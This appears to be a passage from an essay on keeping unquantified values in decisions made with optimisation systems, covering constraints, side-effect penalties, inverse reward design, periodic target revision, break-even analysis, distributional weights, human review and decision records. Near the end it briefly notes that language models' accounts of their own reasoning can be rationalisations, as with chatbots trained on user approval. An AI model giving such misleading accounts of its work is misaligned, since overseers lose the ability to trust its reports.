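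Systems that work seldom attract attention, even when they come from the same designers. The MIT team also wrote a program to plan Boston's school bus routes, which reduced the number of buses by 7 percent in the summer of 2017. The schools were still using it the following year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. The program's target must also leave out much, such as whether a child rides with her friends, but a researcher who collected only scandals would miss this case.

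Judging public systems by their scandals can also make them look better than they are, because some harms stay hidden. Boston parents saw the new school timetable nine months before it was due to take effect and could tell at once what it meant for their families. The American health-cost algorithm passed over sick patients who had no way of knowing it, and the bias came out only because researchers obtained the data. People who are poor, ill or afraid of losing a benefit may also find it harder to complain than parents who can fill a public meeting.

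A better estimate would require a list of all the systems in use, including the routine ones. An evaluator could pick some at random, ask the people affected what each system leaves out, and check whether those things have got worse. Public registers like Amsterdam's, which still lists Smart Check, are a reasonable place to start. But they include only the systems that an authority knows about and chooses to report. The acting chairman of the NEH, for example, did not know that anyone was using ChatGPT to select his agency's grants.

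## Ways to keep unquantified values in the decision

An authority that knows a system leaves out something people care about can change the system, the analysis officials read with its output, or how they decide. Each method needs something that may be missing, such as a variable to measure, an agreed comparison, or an official with time to consider the decision.

### Constraints

A designer can protect a value with a constraint by finding a variable that falls when the value is harmed, setting a minimum for it, and having the program look for the best option that meets the minimum. Nobody has to say how much the value is worth. The town council that required two buses on the estate line never had to compare isolation with trips, though it could see that the rule meant 600 fewer trips a day.

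But a constraint protects only the values it covers. On the website described earlier, utility was the sum of revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being, and the program raised only the first two. The table shows what the results would be under different constraints.

| Constraint | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
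| Diversity at least 5 | 6.12 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 5 each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Diversity and well-being at least 6.78 each | 2 | 6.78 | 6.78 | 17.6 |

When the designer protects only diversity, the program reduces well-being as far as it can, and the site ends up slightly worse than its starting value of 17.6. The program also stops exactly at each minimum, so the result depends heavily on the number the designer picks.

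Constraints can conflict. After a jump in oil prices, a central bank may have no interest rate that keeps inflation below 3 percent without pushing output below its sustainable level. Someone then has to decide which limit to relax. When outcomes are uncertain, a designer can rarely guarantee that no one will lose their home because of a policy. She can only limit the probability, so she has to choose another number for the acceptable risk.

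### Penalties for side effects

A designer who cannot list the omitted values might tell the program to disturb the world as little as possible. The program then maximises

proxy − μ*D*

where *D* measures how much it changes the world and μ (mu) is the size of the penalty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a version that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017, in which *D* is the difference between the likely state of the world with the system and the likely state if the system had never existed.

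Ideally, the program would leave every omitted value unchanged, but this can make improvement impossible, as the last row of the table shows. The website already uses all of its users' attention, so the program cannot improve anything without changing diversity or well-being.

The ideal is also hard to reach, because the program would have to avoid affecting what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call "a presumably large and unknown set of attributes". If the designer instead penalises change in general, she has to measure it, which means deciding, for example, whether closing a library is a bigger change than moving a school's start time by an hour. *D* then includes the weights she hoped to avoid.

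A penalty on change also makes existing problems harder to fix. In Boston, it would have spared families the disruption of new school start times but favoured keeping the racial gap in early starts.

### Treating the target as evidence

Designers write a target with certain situations in mind. A program could therefore treat the target as evidence of what they want instead of a complete statement of it. Researchers call this **inverse reward design**. The program starts with several possible goals and uses Bayes' rule to update how likely each one is:

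P(goal | target) ∝ P(target | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". A goal becomes more likely if designers who had it would probably have written this target.

Suppose the estate had a railway station when the town council told its program to maximise bus trips, and the station has since closed. The council may care only about the number of trips, or it may also care about isolation and consider leaving the estate without transport as bad as losing 2,000 trips a day. The program initially assigns each possibility a probability of 50 percent. While the trains ran, the council would have set the same target in either case, so the target does not change these probabilities. The expected harm of sending no bus is therefore equal to losing 1,000 trips a day. Sending one reduces the total by only 300, so the program sends it.

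If the estate had never had a station, a council that cared about isolation would probably have mentioned it. If such a council would have been one-ninth as likely as a council that didn't care to write a target that counted only trips, the chance that isolation matters falls to 10 percent and the expected harm falls to 200 trips, so the program keeps its buses in the centre.

The method works only if isolation is on the program's list of possible goals, so somebody must already have thought of it. It also assumes that designers choose sensible targets for the situations they know. The makers of the American health-care algorithm chose cost as the target for the same hospitals where it went wrong, so a program that relied on their choice would have treated cost as their real goal.

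Another objection is democratic. A parliament may leave employment out of a central bank's mandate on purpose, and a program that still gave weight to employment, in case parliament had forgotten it, would be overruling a lawful decision. It would be safer for the program to report its doubt and let officials ask parliament.

### Revising the target at intervals

People can also correct a target as they see its effects. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and keeps the target, replaces it or switches the program off.

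This alone guarantees very little. If the program might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the program is efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted value only when doing so frees resources for something in its target.

They then prove that the program will improve matters, at least for small changes, if its target contains the values with the highest sensitivity. Sensitivity is how much utility rises for each unit of the shared resource spent on a value. On the website, it is 1/(2*s*) for a value at level *s*. Revenue and engagement each start at 2, with a sensitivity of 0.25, while diversity and well-being each start at 6.78, with a sensitivity of 0.07, so revenue and engagement belong in the target.

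The program must also move slowly enough for people to react. If it raises revenue and engagement by one unit each between reviews, the reviewer sees them reach 3, 4 and then 5. At 5, all four values have the same sensitivity, and she can stop the program with utility at its maximum of 20. If it raises them by five units each between reviews, they reach 7 by the first review, and utility has fallen to 16.

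Revision works even better if the program can hold the values outside its target constant. The reviewer puts the most and least sensitive values in the target and changes the pair as needed. On the website, she could first have the program balance revenue against diversity, which brings both to about 5, and then balance engagement against well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure always leads to the best possible state under their assumptions, one of which is that trade-offs never improve as the program continues. They acknowledge that both parts of the procedure would be hard to build.

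The reviewer has to know which values matter most at the moment, which the designers often did not know. In monetary policy, the reviewer would also have to wait, because the Fed's committee could meet eight times before seeing the full effect of a program's first target. Reviews also achieve little if the people who can change the target ignore them, as Australian officials ignored the tribunal rulings on Robodebt.

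### Describing effects in words

American regulators have decades of experience with values they cannot price. Since the 1980s, presidents have required agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations. President Clinton's 1993 executive order, which still applies, requires agencies to include effects that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider" (McCabe, 2026, *EPA’s new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). Analysts therefore quantify the effects they can and describe the rest in words.

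Such descriptions sometimes change the outcome. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) discusses a rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation adopted it even though it expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could price came to only $265 million to $396 million. Many of the people killed by reversing cars are very young children, and sometimes the driver is the child's own parent, whose lifelong anguish is not included in the standard dollar value for a death. The department also mentioned the risk to old and disabled people and the fact that cameras make parking easier.

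Values described only in words can also get too little weight. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing smog and fine particles. McCabe, who worked on air-quality rules at the agency under President Obama, argues that officials can no longer clearly compare those benefits with the costs to industry, and that pollution will almost certainly increase.

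A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), partly defends the agency. The EPA said its old figures implied more certainty than the evidence allowed, and it still estimates how much pollution each rule prevents. The Clean Air Act also requires it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health. The law may limit the damage McCabe expects, but officials with wide discretion are likely to give more attention to costs stated in dollars than to benefits described in words.

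In both cases, the agency's leaders decided how much the words should count. This may be unavoidable. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) considers the view that combining the two kinds of evidence is basically a value judgement for the President and his appointees. It also discusses whether analysts can help them make that judgement.

### Break-even analysis

Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, recommends **break-even analysis**. Instead of estimating what an unquantified benefit is worth, analysts calculate how much it would have to be worth to justify the cost:

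*v* = (*C* − *B*) / *n*

Here *C* is the cost, *B* is the total of the priced benefits, and *n* is the number of people who receive the unpriced benefit.

Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year, has no benefits that analysts can price, and spares 1,000 people a serious indignity. The rule is justified only if sparing each person is worth at least $500,000. Officials still have to decide whether it is, but they now have a specific question to answer. Sunstein suggests three ways to answer it.

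Sometimes analysts know the minimum or maximum worth of a benefit they can't measure exactly. Suppose people who use wheelchairs would pay $200 a year to be able to use public toilets without help. Sunstein argues that this figure may understate what access is worth to them, but officials could treat it as a minimum. If a rule that provides access for 10,000 people costs $1.5 million a year, it passes, because access only has to be worth $150 to each of them. If the rule costs $5 million, access has to be worth $500 to each person, and officials can't tell from the minimum whether it is.

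Officials can also compare the benefit with something that already has a dollar value. When Sunstein wrote, American agencies valued preventing a death at about $9 million, based on evidence that people will pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying. At that rate, $500 million is the value of preventing about 56 deaths a year. Officials can then ask whether sparing 1,000 people the indignity matters as much as preventing those deaths.

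If analysts have neither a limit nor a comparison, they should state what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified. Sunstein accepts that in rare cases officials may simply have to pick.

The same calculation would work for a program that recommends interest rates. In the earlier choice between policy A (5 percent inflation) and policy B (3 percent inflation and a slump), a λ of 0.8 gives A a loss of 9 and B a loss of 8.2, so the program recommends B. It could also report that the recommendation would switch to A if the slump did further harm, such as damage to public trust, that was as bad as inflation rising from 3 to 3.34 percent under B. A committee that saw this small margin might well choose A.

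The result of a break-even analysis depends on the estimates that go into it. If the rule might help anywhere from 500 to 5,000 people, the break-even value per person ranges from $1 million down to $100,000. The method also gives a single figure for all the unquantified benefits together, so if the rule protects privacy as well as dignity, the $500,000 has to cover both.

Some people will object that dignity has no equivalent in money. Sunstein agrees that human goods differ in kind, but says that officials who decide whether to protect dignity cannot avoid assigning it some value. Those who reject that claim can still use a break-even figure in a limited way, to show what officials would give up to protect people's dignity, without claiming that the two are equivalent.

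### Circular A-4 and distributional weights

Federal agencies follow Circular A-4 when they compare costs and benefits. The White House budget office first issued it in 2003 and published a major revision in November 2023. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, 2025) explains that the revision gave agencies new options, including distributional weights based on how much an extra dollar is worth to people with different incomes. An earlier draft had also recommended such weights, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

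The revision lasted little more than a year. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). The 2003 version was still in place when Cordes wrote *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* in February 2026. The budget office had made similar revisions to a companion document, Circular A-94, and had not withdrawn them when Robinson wrote *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

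Cordes, one of eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for the budget office, wanted agencies to study who gains and who loses from a regulation. But he opposed building those findings into the total of costs and benefits. Suppose a rule costs rich households $120 million and brings poor households $100 million. Without weights, the rule has a net loss of $20 million. If each dollar counts double for the poor households, it has a net gain of $80 million. Someone who saw only the second figure would not know that the rule costs more than it brings in. Cordes preferred to show the unweighted result and describe the gains and losses of each group separately. If agencies did use weights, he wanted them to show the unweighted result first.

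Cordes also doubts the basis for the weights. Economists often assume that an extra dollar means less to a person as she gets richer. Cordes argues that this assumption rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, and that it does not show how much a dollar means to one person compared with another. He would leave the weighting to decision-makers and the political process.

Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weights as practical for many agencies and helpful in overcoming a bias against people with low incomes. This defense has merit because counting every dollar equally is also a choice of weights. Showing the results with and without distributional weights would address Cordes's main concern without hiding that choice.

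Cost-benefit analysis sometimes leaves out a number that is already known. Under standard rules, a tax payment is a loss to the taxpayer and an equal gain to the government, so the two cancel. In 2024, the US Treasury announced measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which it expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. The Trump administration later proposed to reverse some of these measures. According to Leiserson's *Reforming regulation*, the administration's analysis found only one economic effect, a $163 million saving in paperwork costs for businesses. Leiserson wants to exempt rules on taxes and benefits from cost-benefit analysis. Such rules made up about half of those the White House reviewed between 2002 and 2023.

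### Weights chosen by a legislature or by citizens

A parliament or a panel of citizens could set the weights in advance. Few members would know what value to give λ, but they could choose between policies.

Suppose a panel prefers policy B to policy A, which implies that λ is below 8/9. The panel then compares B with the policy halfway between the two, which has inflation at 4 percent and output 1.5 percent below its sustainable level. The loss is 1 + 9λ for B and 4 + 2.25λ for the halfway policy, so if the panel prefers the halfway policy, λ is above 4/9. The central bank's program could then reject any interest rate that does worse than another for every λ between 4/9 and 8/9, and let the committee choose among the remaining rates.

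The panel needs to see how each policy would affect people, which the consultations in Boston and England did not show. Members may also have reasons that the formula leaves out. If some chose B because they expected inflation to cause unrest, the λ inferred from their choice would understate the weight they give to output.

Majority votes can form a cycle, as the three councillors' votes did, and no value of λ fits a cycle. The public's priorities also change, so a parliament could keep the weights until a set review date instead of changing them after every bad month. A parliament adds authority, because voters can remove the people who chose the weights.

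### Whether human reviewers catch what is missing

Governments often promise that a person will check what a system recommends. The earlier examples give mixed evidence on how well this works. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County reduced their tool's bias, but the hospital doctors made little difference, and expert analysts mostly deferred to their AI agents.

Reviewers are more likely to help if they have information the system lacks and see the cases it rejects as well as those it selects. The hospital doctors, for instance, got no prompt about patients with low scores.

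An authority that wants to know whether review helps has to count the errors reviewers add as well as the ones they correct. Suppose a system gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 15 of these but also overrules 5 percent of the 980 good ones, which adds 49 new errors. With the 5 she missed, there are now 54 errors instead of 20. If she overruled only 1 percent of the good ones, there would be about 15.

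When a value is left out, it may not be clear what counts as an error. A reviewer told only to check the accuracy of England's exam grades would have overlooked individual merit. She would have needed instructions to look for the missing value and the power to act on what she found. The acting chairman of the humanities agency objected to some of the cancellations but could not stop them.

### Tracing how AI shaped a decision

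Human control can weaken even where people make every final decision. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (October 2026) argues that a system that influences which trends and risks a central bank pays attention to also influences the reasoning that follows. Officials who wait until the last stage to look closely may therefore be too late.

Mustacchi wants central banks to be able to reconstruct any important contribution from AI, though she does not ask them to publish every model. The banks should know what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations the reviewers found, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it.

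For the ECB's inflation model, such a record could state that the model's range lay above the official projection, that an economist had checked whether unusual energy prices explained the gap, and that the Governing Council had heard about the risk before it voted. If the decision later turned out badly, the European Parliament could ask whether the model was wrong, the check was careless, or the council had ignored a warning.

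Mustacchi does not test her argument, but the cancelled humanities grants support it. If a record had accompanied the list from one official to the next, the acting chairman would have learned of ChatGPT's role in the list before the letters went out.

A record can improve a bad decision only if somebody reads it. It may also mislead if it relies on a language model's account of its own reasoning, which can be a rationalisation, as it often was with the chatbots trained on user approval. The record should therefore include both the system's explanation, if it gives one, and what officials did with the output, which they can testify to.

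### Which method suits which value

The table compares the methods by the four reasons, given at the start, for calling a value non-quantitative.

| Method | Nobody has measured it | People dispute its weight | It has no common unit with other values | It concerns how people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Only with a usable proxy | Moves the dispute to the limit | Yes | Can rule out some methods, such as selecting by religion |
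| Penalty for side effects | Partly, if the change is detectable | No | No, since measuring change needs weights | No |
| Inverse reward design | Partly, by raising a doubt | No | No | No |
| Revision at intervals | Yes, if the harm shows in time | Lets people change the weight | Partly | Depends on who revises |
| Description in words | Yes | Leaves it to officials | Yes | Can report an objection |
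| Break-even analysis | Yes, if analysts can count those affected | Shows which weights would change the decision | Only as a statement of what people give up | No |
| Weights from a legislature or panel | No | Yes | No | Yes, by giving authority |
| Human review | Yes, if reviewers see what the data omit | Reviewers apply their own | Yes | Only if they can change the result |
| Traceable records | No | Show who chose | No | Yes, by making officials answerable |

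A central bank could use several of these methods for the public cost of inflation. It could ask pensioners how rising prices affect them and describe their worry to the committee in words. It could have its program report how much that worry would have to matter to change the recommended rate, and ask parliament for a range of weights on jobs and prices. If workers who lost their jobs said that nobody had the right to impose this on them, the bank would have to point to the law that gave it the power, the people who used that power and the reasons they recorded, because improving the program would not answer the objection.
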